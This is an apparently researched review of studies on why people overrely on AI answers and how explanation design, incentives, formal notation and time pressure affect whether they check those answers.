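The third experiment tested whether overreliance would disappear if the explanation made the AI's errors obvious. It used only large mazes and added two versions of the highlighted path. Sixteen people saw a path that stopped where it hit a wall, and 15 others saw one that continued but turned blue after the wall. The researchers compared these people with groups of 85 people from the earlier experiments who had seen no explanation, written directions or an ordinary highlighted path.

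When the highlighted path stopped at the wall, people accepted fewer wrong answers than when they had written directions or no explanation. It was unclear whether they also accepted fewer than with the ordinary highlighted path (a difference of 1.48, with an interval from −0.49 to 3.60). When the path turned blue, people accepted 0% of the wrong answers.

The 0% is an imprecise estimate because it comes from only 45 decisions by 15 people, who each saw three wrong suggestions. Even if 18% of all users would accept at least one of the three, there would be about a 5% chance that none of 15 people did. This experiment was also exploratory, with no predictions registered in advance.

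The blue path also left participants little to check, because the researchers knew where the AI had gone wrong and coloured the path accordingly. A real system could do this only if it could detect its own error, in which case it would be better to withhold the answer. Still, these participants rejected the AI's answer when an error was obvious, even though they earned no bonus for being right.

### Raising the stakes

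In the fourth experiment, 114 people worked on large mazes, half of them with highlighted paths. Everyone earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. The researchers added one error, for a total of 4 wrong suggestions in 16 mazes, so that they could divide the wrong suggestions evenly between the two bonuses.

In this experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was fifty times larger, as the account predicts. The highlighted path, which made the answer easier to check, again reduced overreliance, and by more than the larger bonus did (2.47 compared with 0.93).

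The effect of the bonus might be smaller if each person saw only one rate. The researchers showed everyone both because people judge a reward by comparing it with other rewards they know about, and 1 cent looks worse beside 50. They also combine people with and without the highlighted path when reporting the bonus's effect, so we can't tell whether the extra money made people check the path or solve more mazes from scratch.

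Money was clearly not the only reason people made an effort. In the first three experiments a right answer earned nothing extra, so people who cared only about money would have had no reason to check. Yet the highlighted path still reduced overreliance on large mazes. In the biography experiment by Zhang and colleagues, each correct answer earned a penny and the AI was wrong on 5 of 19 biographies, so a perfect check was worth about a quarter of a penny, or just over one second of work at the average rate of pay. Participants still rejected most of the wrong suggestions on easy biographies. They may have wanted to do the job properly, or the errors may have been obvious from the reading they were doing anyway.

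The fifth experiment measured how many credits people would give up for an explanation. Its 76 participants chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer credits. The first offer for the maze with an explanation was 50 credits. If the person turned it down, the offer rose to 75, and if they accepted, it fell to 25. After five choices, the offer settled near the amount that made the two options equally attractive to the person. Someone whose offer settled at 70 credits was giving up 30 for the explanation.

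One group of 38 people valued the highlighted path 17 credits more on medium mazes than on small ones. Another 38, who did only medium mazes, valued it 18.6 credits (about 1.9 cents) more than written directions. So participants noticed how much effort each explanation saved and gave up money to avoid that effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this as evidence that people decide strategically to overrely on AI. But the experiment doesn't show that the people who valued an explanation most also caught more errors. People would probably pay to avoid effort even if they accepted AI answers mostly out of habit, which is a rival account of overreliance.

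### From mazes to real work

The maze experiments are good at isolating the effort of checking, because the same path can be easy or hard to follow and participants need no special knowledge to find a wall. But mazes differ from most tasks for which people want AI advice, because every wrong explanation contained a visible error that anyone who followed the path to the end would find. In the earlier example of a mixed film review, someone could check every highlighted word and see nothing wrong. Checking a maze path catches nearly all errors, but checking a typical feature-importance explanation may catch few, so it may be worth little effort.

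Vasconcelos and colleagues had first tried a more realistic task, in which people answered questions using Wikipedia text with the answer highlighted. The text was one paragraph long in the easy version and five in the hard version. They registered two such studies but stopped both well short of the planned number of participants because the effects did not appear large, and they did not publish the results.

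The researchers think the hard version of the task was too easy. Among people who did it without highlights, at least 7 of 17 in one study and 17 of 57 in the other described skimming or searching for key words. This interpretation fits the cost-benefit account, but the researchers arrived at it after the studies had failed. They also changed one of their hypotheses, at first expecting explanations to make easy tasks take more effort and later expecting no difference. They registered the main maze predictions before testing them, which makes those results more convincing. But the account's clearest successes come from a task that the researchers chose after a more realistic one had not worked.

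In pilot studies of the maze task, the results also changed with small changes to the screen, such as adding a progress bar, naming the AI or stating its accuracy. A progress bar doesn't make a maze harder to check, so the size of the effects may depend on details that have little to do with checking.

Other experiments used tasks a little closer to everyday ones. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes a study in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and another in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Explanations that showed only part of the solution reduced overreliance. The researchers left gaps to make people engage with the task rather than to make checking as easy as possible, so the result doesn't clearly favour the cost-benefit account. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that interventions which make people think first work by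 increasing the effort needed to accept an answer. They may be right, but the account becomes hard to disprove if any successful intervention can count as a change in effort.

These experiments did not test high-stakes work. A doctor has much more reason to avoid a mistake than someone earning 50 cents for a maze, but checking a diagnosis may also take much longer. The account predicts more checking only if the benefit rises by more than the effort. Few explanations may be easy enough to check. Helena Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI that developers don't have many methods for producing explanations that are substantially easier to verify than the task is to do.

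### How much checking would pay?

People who review an AI's work can usually choose how long to spend on it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who checks a draft written by an AI. The draft contains an error with probability *q*. If there is one, the worker takes κ minutes on average to find it, and each further minute has the same chance of revealing it. An error takes *R* minutes to repair if the worker finds it, and *c* minutes to deal with later if not.

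Another minute of checking is worth it as long as it saves more than a minute of expected work later. It may save a lot at first, but the longer the worker searches without finding an error, the less likely it is that one remains. The best time to spend on checking is κ × ln(*q*/*q*†), where *q* is the AI's error rate and *q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*). If *q* is below *q*†, the worker should not check at all.

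In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it loses 600 minutes. The threshold *q*† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The table applies the formula to four error rates.

| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Share of wrong drafts accepted (overreliance) | Errors missed per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 4% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 17% | 8.5 |
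| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 0 minutes | 100% | 5 |

As the AI improves, this worker's overreliance rises from 4% to 100%, even though the worker always makes the best choice. The number of missed errors stays the same until the AI is good enough not to check. A high overreliance rate therefore doesn't prove that someone is careless, because with a very accurate AI it may be the result of a sensible decision. (The constant number of missed errors depends on how the model describes searching. Lijo found that it no longer holds exactly under other assumptions.)

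The result also depends on who loses time when an error is missed. Suppose a missed error wastes 600 minutes, but the worker loses only 60 of them and colleagues or customers lose the rest. For the worker, checking is then worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above 5/(60 − 10) = 10%. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the worker has no reason to check, although counting all 600 minutes would justify checking for 8.9 minutes.

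*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses how workers and employers can differ over whether checking is worth the effort. In its default example, success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. Some checks are therefore worthwhile for the employer but not for the worker, who may skip them without being biased or mistaken about the AI. Raising the stakes for an organisation may not lead to more checking unless the person doing the checking shares those stakes.

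Their model also predicts sudden changes in behaviour. If handing a task to the AI is even slightly better for a worker than doing it by hand, the worker does best to hand it over every time. Therefore, if two people are almost equally good at spotting errors, one may still do every task by hand while the other delegates all of them. Both models describe ideal decision-makers, and neither shows that real workers behave this way.

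### What people expect the AI to get wrong

A person deciding whether to check has to guess the AI's error rate, and Lijo calculates what happens if the guess is wrong. In the example above, a worker who believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, as long as the true error rate is high enough that even this worker still does some checking. But the extra missed errors raise the total time lost by 33.5 minutes. Believing that errors are ten times more common than they are wastes only about 7 minutes on unnecessary checking. So someone who is unsure how reliable an AI is should usually lean towards checking more.

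Lijo tested how beliefs about error rates affected an AI reviewer that checked figures in drafts written by another AI. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each draft. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when it had the true error rate. The test shows that a reviewer can behave as the model predicts, but this reviewer's instructions stated the costs, and people may respond differently.

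Whether people check an AI's answer may depend more on their expectations than on the features of that answer. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants answered questions with a chatbot and could search the web to check what it told them. Their decision to check depended mainly on views they already held, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some checked regardless of context, while others trusted the chatbot by default. Overreliance on the chatbot persisted even though participants could check its answers.

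This is evidence against the idea that people weigh each answer separately. It is compatible with a looser version of the cost-benefit account, in which people form a general view of how often chatbots are wrong and decide once whether checking is worthwhile. Someone who expects one error in a thousand answers has little reason to check any of them. But if that expectation is wrong, making individual explanations easier to check may help little, because the person has already decided not to check.

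Correcting the expectation takes a lot of checking. In Lijo's example, a worker would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the true error rate was below the 0.85% threshold. Few people are likely to do this before they start accepting answers unchecked, and after that they have less chance to find out that they were wrong. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates this problem with users who can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or spend effort verifying it. They learn the truth about the AI's accuracy only when they verify, and unchecked answers give them a noisier and overly optimistic impression of it.

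## Why are exact rules, formulas and long step lists still hard to check?

An AI may explain its answer completely, with a full set of rules, a formula or a list of every step. To check the answer, the reader still has to work out what the explanation means for the case at hand and remember the intermediate results along the way. In the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people who received the exact written maze directions accepted about as many wrong answers as people who received no explanation.

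### A prescription for an alien

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) uses a puzzle in which the participant plays a doctor who must choose one medicine for a sick alien. The screen lists the alien's symptoms and a "treatment plan", a set of rules for that alien alone. In one example, the alien has bloating, brain fog, migraine, thirst and vomiting. The AI recommends tranquilizers and gives low blood pressure as the reason. This alien's plan has eight rules.

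| What the alien must have | What follows |
|---|---|
| Any of: brain fog, neck pain, seizures, shortness of breath | Broken bones |
| Bloating, plus brain fog or slurred speech, plus any of: seizures, sleepiness, slurred speech | Fast heart rate |
| Any of: brain fog, confusion, seizures, shortness of breath | Low blood pressure |
| Any of: aching joints, shortness of breath, sleepiness | Stimulants |
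| All of: bloating, low blood pressure, migraine, thirst | Tranquilizers |
| Any of: aching joints, confusion, jaundice, shortness of breath | Antibiotics |
| Thirst, plus broken bones or seizures, plus aching joints or vomiting | Vitamins |
| Any of: jaundice, neck pain, rash, plus rash or slurred speech | Laxatives |

The plan may permit more than one medicine, and the best is the one that addresses the most observed symptoms.

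To confirm that the plan permits tranquilizers, the reader finds the tranquilizer rule and sees that bloating, migraine and thirst are on the symptom list, but low blood pressure isn't. The reader then has to keep the unfinished rule in mind, find the rule for low blood pressure, see that brain fog is enough to satisfy it, and return to the tranquilizer rule. The two rules have eight conditions in total. The AI's explanation helps by naming the intermediate symptom to look up.

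Confirming that tranquilizers are the best choice takes much longer. The alien has none of the symptoms that would permit stimulants or antibiotics, and none from the first group for laxatives. Vitamins are harder to rule out. Thirst and vomiting are on the list. Broken bones are not, but brain fog leads to them by another rule, so the plan permits vitamins too. The reader then has to count the symptoms each medicine addresses. Tranquilizers address four observed symptoms: bloating, migraine, thirst and, through low blood pressure, brain fog. Vitamins address only thirst, vomiting and brain fog. This comparison adds five rules and 21 conditions to the original eight. The rule for fast heart rate is irrelevant, but the reader learns this only by noticing that no medicine depends on it.

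A shortcut is to notice that tranquilizers address every symptom except vomiting, so a better medicine would have to address all five. Only the vitamin rule includes vomiting, and it doesn't include migraine, so no medicine can be better. This argument is quick to follow, but the reader has to come up with it and will need a different one for the next alien.

If the AI had recommended vitamins because of broken bones, every step of its explanation would have been correct. The reader could have confirmed that the plan permits vitamins and still missed the better medicine. Swaroop and colleagues deliberately included such second-best recommendations because they expected people to overrely on them more easily than on medicines the plan doesn't permit. They gave half a point for a second-best medicine and counted accepting one as overreliance.

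They also class this example as easy. The hard puzzles need more computation but have a similar number of lines of similar length, so participants can't tell by looking at a puzzle how much work it will take. Across their two experiments, 119 of 610 recruits failed the practice questions, though some may not have been trying.

### What each extra rule costs

The alien puzzle grew out of earlier experiments in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which measured how the length and structure of a rule set affect the people who use it. The researchers wrote the rules by hand and presented them as the reasoning of a machine learning system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens. Using aliens meant nobody could rely on what they already knew about food or drugs.

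Participants did three kinds of task. They worked out a recommendation from the rules, checked whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules, or decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change the verdict on a recommendation. The researchers varied the number of lines, the number of terms in each result, and how often conditions were repeated. They also varied the number of new concepts, which are combinations of conditions, such as low blood pressure in the puzzle above, that the reader has to evaluate before using the result elsewhere.

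The table shows how many seconds each change added to a correct answer, averaged over the three tasks.

| Change to the rule set | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each result | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Writing concepts out in place, instead of naming and defining them separately | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |

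Both effects involving concepts were statistically significant in both settings. Judging by the published p-values, the effects of lines and terms were significant only for medicines (the paper's text has "meals", apparently by mistake). Repetition had no significant effect in either setting.

Adding a new concept slowed people down about as much as adding five or six lines. People were faster when the rules spelled out a long expression than when they replaced it with a named concept, although Lage and colleagues had expected the names to save time. The researchers suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. Names may also save time only after readers have learned them. Mathematicians and programmers often define terms, but they use the same ones for years, whereas these participants were given a new set with each alien.

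Participants also took longer to check a recommendation than to work one out from the rules. The difference ranged from 4 to 16 seconds across the six experiments and was significant in four of them. In the maze, by contrast, following a highlighted path is much quicker than finding one. This may be partly because checking a recommendation meant looking up the category of each food in it, while working one out only meant ticking categories such as "grains". The checking question also came first in every set of three, so people had less practice when they reached it. Even so, a rule set doesn't guarantee that checking an answer will be quicker than working it out.

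None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy. That may sound reassuring, but the researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this pushed the effects into response time. They had also recruited 900 people and analysed only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe what checking costs people who are able to do it and have been told to. (A 2018 forerunner with 600 recruits, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), reports small falls in accuracy as explanations grew longer.)

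Outside such an experiment, a person can avoid the extra seconds by accepting the answer. Going from one new concept to five adds about 24 seconds, worth 8 cents at the maze participants' rate of pay. With an AI that is right 80% of the time and a 50-cent bonus, a perfect check was worth 10 cents, so the time spent on four extra concepts would cancel most of that value before the reader had checked the rest of the rules.

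### Reading a model's reasoning

A reasoning trace can be hard to follow even when it is written in ordinary words, because it may include every step the language model tried. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people to rate traces for questions about events that overlapped in time. Each question came with a passage of facts, and one or two of those facts were usually enough to answer it.

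Each participant saw five examples of a single type. One group of 25 read the raw traces of R1, a DeepSeek model that reasons at length before answering. A second group read summaries of those traces in under 100 words, and a third read explanations that another model wrote afterwards. The last group read traces that a program built by picking out the relevant facts from the passage, which made them verifiably correct.

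| Rating | Raw trace | Summary | Later explanation | Verifiably correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The researchers call these figures medians, but they are probably averages, since whole-number ratings could hardly have a median such as 4.84. They report significance tests only for the comparison between the raw traces and the verifiably correct ones. People found the raw traces significantly harder on every measure.

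People found the verifiably correct traces the least mentally demanding even though these traces were exact, so exactness alone doesn't make an explanation tiring to read. The traces pointed readers directly to the facts that answered the question, much as a highlighted sentence in a biography can show where Einstein was born.

The summaries were also easy to read, but a summary can leave out the step that contains the mistake. Participants only rated what they read, so the experiment didn't test whether they would catch more wrong answers with a summary or with the raw trace. Bhambri and colleagues also trained smaller models on each type of text. In three of four cases, the raw traces produced the most accurate model, even though they were the hardest for people to follow.

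### Do symbols impress people who can't read them?

An explanation that readers can't follow doesn't help them judge whether the answer is right. It could make them more cautious, but it could also make the system seem clever.

*Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) draws on an experiment in which people watched three robots cross a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch supplies. The robots made identical moves and differed only in their comments. One gave reasons in sentences, another announced each move without a reason, and the third displayed a column of unlabelled numbers. These numbers were the values the learning algorithm had assigned to the possible moves, and they could show which move had the highest value but not why.

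One group of participants was 96 students on an AI course, and the other was people recruited online who reported no knowledge of AI or programming. The students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but they ranked it as more intelligent (p = .011). Many took the numbers as a sign that an algorithm was controlling the robot, although the same algorithm controlled all three robots. The people without an AI background ranked the announcing robot higher on everything except intelligence, where they had no clear preference. Some of them wrote that the robot with the numbers must be intelligent because they couldn't understand it. *Explainability Pitfalls* describes both groups as having "unwarranted faith in numbers" and warns that a dishonest designer could display manipulated numbers to win trust.

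When participants ranked their confidence that each robot could do its job, the robot that showed numbers did no better than the one that made plain announcements. The students' rankings of the two did not differ significantly (p = .869), and people without an AI background had less confidence in the robot with the numbers (p = .014). Both groups had the most confidence in the robot that gave reasons in sentences, though its lead over plain announcements was not significant among people without an AI background. Nobody had to accept or reject an answer, so the experiment didn't measure reliance. But it suggests that unreadable numbers can make a system look intelligent without making people more willing to depend on it.

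*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested the effect of meaningless mathematics more directly. Eriksson asked 200 people with a master's degree or doctorate and experience of reading research to rate the quality of two published studies from their abstracts, on a scale of 0 to 100. One study was about food sharing among foragers, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job applications. To one abstract, chosen at random, he added an equation and a sentence saying that a mathematical model described "sequential effects". He had taken the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and it made no sense in either abstract.

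| Field of degree | People | Extra points for the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall gain was statistically significant but small compared with the variation between people, which had a standard deviation of 21 points. It came from people outside mathematics, science, technology and medicine. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read over 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson thinks that people without mathematical training couldn't judge the equation and gave it the benefit of the doubt, though he notes that the groups may differ in other ways. He compares his result with an earlier study by Weisberg and colleagues, in which irrelevant neuroscience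 made explanations of psychological findings more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

The added sentence also claimed that the researchers had developed a model, and a reader who knew no mathematics might reasonably have given them credit for that extra work. The experiment didn't test the same sentence without the equation, so it can't separate the effect of the claim from the effect of the symbols. Rating an abstract is also different from deciding whether to accept an answer, and the written maze directions did not appear to increase overreliance. Symbols may therefore raise people's opinion of a piece of work, but there is less evidence that they make people defer.

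### Leaving the steps to a program

A computer can check formal notation, which gives it a great advantage over prose. In a formal proof, every line must follow from earlier lines or stated assumptions by one of a fixed set of rules. Proof-checking software such as Lean rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules. If the checker works properly, the reader can skip the steps, however long the proof is and whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable AI wrote it.

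People still have to make sure that the proved statement matches what they meant. Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts invoices by date, with a proof that it works. The AI proves that the output is always in date order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy this statement, because an empty list has nothing out of order, and the checker would correctly accept the proof. To rule this out, the statement must also require that the output contain exactly the same invoices as the input.

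People also need to check the definitions, because no proof checker can determine whether they match what the company wanted. If "date" in the formal statement means the day someone entered the invoice into the system, and the company wanted the day of issue, the proof will be valid and the invoices will still be in the wrong order. Statements and definitions are usually much shorter than proofs, so checking them instead of the proof still saves work.

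Engineers who design a system that controls physical machinery usually collect its requirements in ordinary language, then translate them into formal logic. According to *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), language models can help with this translation but make mistakes, so a person has to supervise them closely. That person must be able to read a formal statement and notice when it permits something nobody wanted.

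### Can people tell what a formula permits?

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this skill with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. STL stands for signal temporal logic, a language for stating what must happen and when. One of its symbols means that a condition holds throughout a period, and another means that it holds at some moment in the period.

Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into the red players, who stood still. A specification for blue's movements appeared beside the grid, and participants had to judge whether every plan that met it would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could meet it, or that some plan could meet it and still lose.

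Suppose the specification says that blue must reach the flag by step 10 and be home at step 20. This allows blue to run into a red player on the way. A reader who pictures a sensible route and sees that it wins may miss this flaw and call the specification valid. One good plan doesn't rule out bad ones, so the reader has to look for a bad plan that the specification permits. Likewise, in the alien puzzle, confirming that the plan permits a medicine doesn't rule out a better one.

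Each participant judged 30 specifications and got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing at random among three answers would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, more than the average participant got. Lack of incentive probably doesn't fully explain the low scores, since each correct answer earned 67 cents, more than the larger bonus in the maze experiments.

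People were much better at recognising valid specifications than at spotting those that allowed blue to lose, which they got wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. This is the worse error for someone supervising a machine, because they could approve a specification that permits an accident.

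The researchers presented the specifications as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. If unfamiliar symbols had been the main problem, the English version should have helped. It replaced the symbols with words, but readers still had to work out everything the specification permitted, which is harder. A study of students learning Z, another formal language, also suggests this. Siu and colleagues report that the students interpreted individual symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% and incomplete operations only 63%.

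Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.28), and scores varied widely among the 13 familiar participants. They were also very confident, about equally whether they were right or wrong. The other participants were slightly more confident when right, but the researchers consider the difference too small to matter in practice. A reviewer's confidence was therefore almost useless for deciding which judgments to recheck.

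Thirteen is a small number, and experts don't usually check specifications by hand in an unfamiliar game. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study of students and researchers who knew a related logic, and found higher scores. Those participants only had to decide whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula, which is much easier than considering every possible sequence. They too generally found mismatches harder to recognise than matches.

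Few researchers seem to have asked whether people can check exact rules, formulas or long step lists. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic specifications as interpretable by humans, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

A program could do some of this work by searching for a plan that meets the specification and still loses. But someone would first have to define losing formally, and people would then have to check that definition. This is easy for a board game and much harder for a car in traffic. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people examples of behaviour that a specification permits, or asking them to choose the valid specification from several instead of judging one alone. They also suggest training people to look for ways to break rules, as auditors do. The experiment did not test any of these ideas.

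## What does time pressure do to checking?

A check that takes 30 seconds uses a tenth of a five-minute consultation but half of a one-minute one. People in a hurry may therefore check less and accept more wrong answers. Haste may also strengthen anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from the first answer one sees. Adjusting takes effort, so a hurried person may stop sooner and end up closer to the AI's answer.

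When more cases are waiting, time spent checking one case is taken from the next. Suppose a person needs *s* seconds to read a case and enter the AI's answer, and a check that catches and corrects every error takes another *c* seconds. If the AI's accuracy is *a*, accepting everything yields *a*/*s* right answers per second, and checking everything yields 1/(*s* + *c*). Checking yields more only if *c* is less than *s*(1 − *a*)/*a*. If *s* is 40 seconds and the AI is right 80% of the time, that limit is 10 seconds. At 95% accuracy, it is about 2 seconds.

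This calculation leaves out the harm that wrong answers do. If each wrong answer cancels out three right ones, checking an answer from the 80% accurate AI is worth up to 160 seconds.

### Timers on the alien puzzles

Swaroop and colleagues studied time pressure with the puzzle in which people use rules to choose the best medicine for a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The best medicine earned one point and a second-best one earned half a point, so the AI alone averaged 0.70 points. Accepting a second-best recommendation still counted as overreliance.

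To create time pressure, the researchers put two timers on the screen. One counted down the whole session, and the other allowed 60 seconds per puzzle. The puzzle timer turned orange with 10 seconds left, then red, and then counted into negative numbers. People could keep working on a puzzle after the 60 seconds ran out.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with the timers on in every other block. Among those who saw the AI's advice before answering, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, but the difference was not significant (p = .13).

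The timers seem to have affected the untimed blocks too. People who started with an untimed block worked faster in their second untimed block, which followed a timed one. Swaroop and colleagues think people had learned a quick way of working and kept using it. Practice may explain some of the extra speed, but either way, the later untimed blocks don't show how people work when they haven't been hurried.

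The second experiment avoided this problem by giving 316 people a single block of 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or with none. Overreliance among people who saw the advice first was 41% without timers and 59% with them, a significant difference (p = .008).

| Help from the AI | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers | Seconds per puzzle, timers | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers |
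|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice before answering | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Random mix of the three | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

With timers, people who saw the advice first behaved almost identically in the two experiments, taking about 40 seconds per puzzle and accepting just under 60% of the inferior recommendations. Without timers, they took 48 seconds in the first experiment and 76 in the second. This gap supports the idea that hurried behaviour had spread to the untimed blocks, although the shorter blocks may also have made people feel rushed.

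Overreliance did not rise under time pressure in the mixed group, which saw the AI's advice first on only some puzzles. Without timers, people in this group accepted more inferior recommendations on those puzzles than people who always saw the advice first (p = .001). The researchers call this a scarcity effect: people rely more on advice they get less often. The effect disappeared with timers. Time pressure therefore increased deference most clearly among people who always saw the advice first.

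### Why deferring cost so little

Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's advice before answering accepted more inferior recommendations than those who answered first, but they spent 14 seconds less on each puzzle. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups that received advice, either with timers (p = .45) or without them (p = .24).

One reason is that hurried people averaged only 0.51 points on their own. Someone who rejected a second-best medicine, worth 0.5 points, and then scored that average would gain almost nothing. Rejecting a wrong medicine would gain about half a point, but only one recommendation in five was wrong.

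Speed mattered more than accuracy. At the average pace and score in the table, a person working with timers would earn about 22 points in 20 minutes if they saw the AI's advice first, 17 if they answered before seeing it, and 14 without the AI. These figures are rough because they treat group averages as one person's results.

Participants were not only trying to maximize their points. Someone who accepted every recommendation after 10 seconds would have earned about 84 points, but the researchers had stressed the importance of treating patients correctly. Time pressure made participants defer more, but even the hurried ones rejected 41% of the inferior recommendations.

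Some people also deferred much more than others. Those who accepted more of the AI's inferior recommendations in the first ten minutes tended to accept more in the next ten, with or without timers. When the researchers split participants in half by overreliance, only the half that overrelied less did better than both the AI alone and people without AI. This is partly because accepting inferior answers lowers the score by definition, but the pattern mostly held when the researchers grouped people by their first ten minutes and compared their scores in the next ten. Personality questions, including some on need for cognition, did not significantly predict who would overrely.

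### Is it anchoring or too little time to read?

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats anchoring as giving the AI's answer too much weight. In the model, a person choosing between two answers multiplies three ratios, which measure how strongly the facts of the case, the AI's prediction and the person's prior leaning each favour one answer over the other. Each ratio has an exponent, which is 1 for an ideal reasoner. Anchoring means that the exponent on the AI's prediction is greater than 1.

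Suppose a student's record makes failing a class three times as likely as passing, but an AI that is right 70% of the time predicts a pass. The AI's prediction favours a pass by 70 to 30, or 2.33. A person with no prior leaning should therefore put the odds of failing at 3/2.33 = 1.29 and reject the prediction. If the person instead gives the AI's prediction an exponent of 2, the odds drop to 3/2.33² = 0.55 and the person accepts it.

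A person who has read too little of the record can make the same mistake without any anchoring. If the exponent on the facts of the case is 0.5, the odds are √3/2.33 = 0.74, and the person again accepts the wrong prediction. The acceptance rate alone can't show whether time pressure made people anchor on the AI's answer or just kept them from reading enough of the case.

Rastogi and colleagues had 47 people predict whether students would pass, using ten facts about each student and an AI's prediction. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. They first practised on 15 students, and the researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate. In the main part, the researchers reversed the AI's prediction on 8 of the 36 students. These were medium-difficulty cases that the AI had got right, so participants had a fair chance of noticing the errors.

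People accepted 52% of these reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 33% when they had 25. The trend was significant, though the 95% interval for the change per extra second ran from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points. For the other students, people disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time, regardless of how much time they had. Extra time therefore helped them reject the reversed predictions without making them more sceptical in general.

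Participants couldn't move on until the time ran out, so accepting an answer quickly didn't let them reach more cases. But 10 seconds may not have been enough to read ten facts, and no group judged the same students without the AI. A second experiment, with 479 people, included such a group. The table shows how often people were right about students for whom the AI made a wrong prediction with low confidence.

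| What people saw besides the student's record | Time per student | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI's prediction | 18 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI's prediction | 10 or 25 seconds, at random | 36.2% |
| AI's prediction | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| AI's prediction, labelled as low confidence | 25 seconds | 43.8% |

With the same 25 seconds, people were right 24 percentage points less often when they saw the AI's wrong prediction. Lack of time can't explain this gap, so it is better evidence of anchoring than the first experiment's result. It also shows that people can defer without being rushed. Having 25 seconds instead of 18 made almost no difference unless people also learned that the AI had low confidence. The experiment had no group that saw the confidence label without the adjusted time limits, so the label may have caused most of the difference.

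Less time did not always lead to more deference. When the AI was confident, people with 10 seconds agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 88.1% for people with 18 seconds. The 10-second group got extra time only when the AI had low confidence, and Rastogi and colleagues suspect that this made the AI seem worse than it was.

### When people answer before the AI

If time pressure keeps people close to the first answer, its effect should depend on whether that answer was their own or the AI's. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had people answer on their own, then see the AI's answer and decide whether to change theirs. With less time for this final decision, people tended to keep their own answer and were less likely to follow the AI. The effect of shortening the time for the first answer depended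 on the task.

This is the opposite of what Swaroop and colleagues found when the AI's advice came first, but anchoring can explain both results. People in a hurry stay close to the answer they already have, whether it came from the AI or from themselves. People who have just worked out an answer also need time to understand why the AI disagrees, and may not have enough of it.

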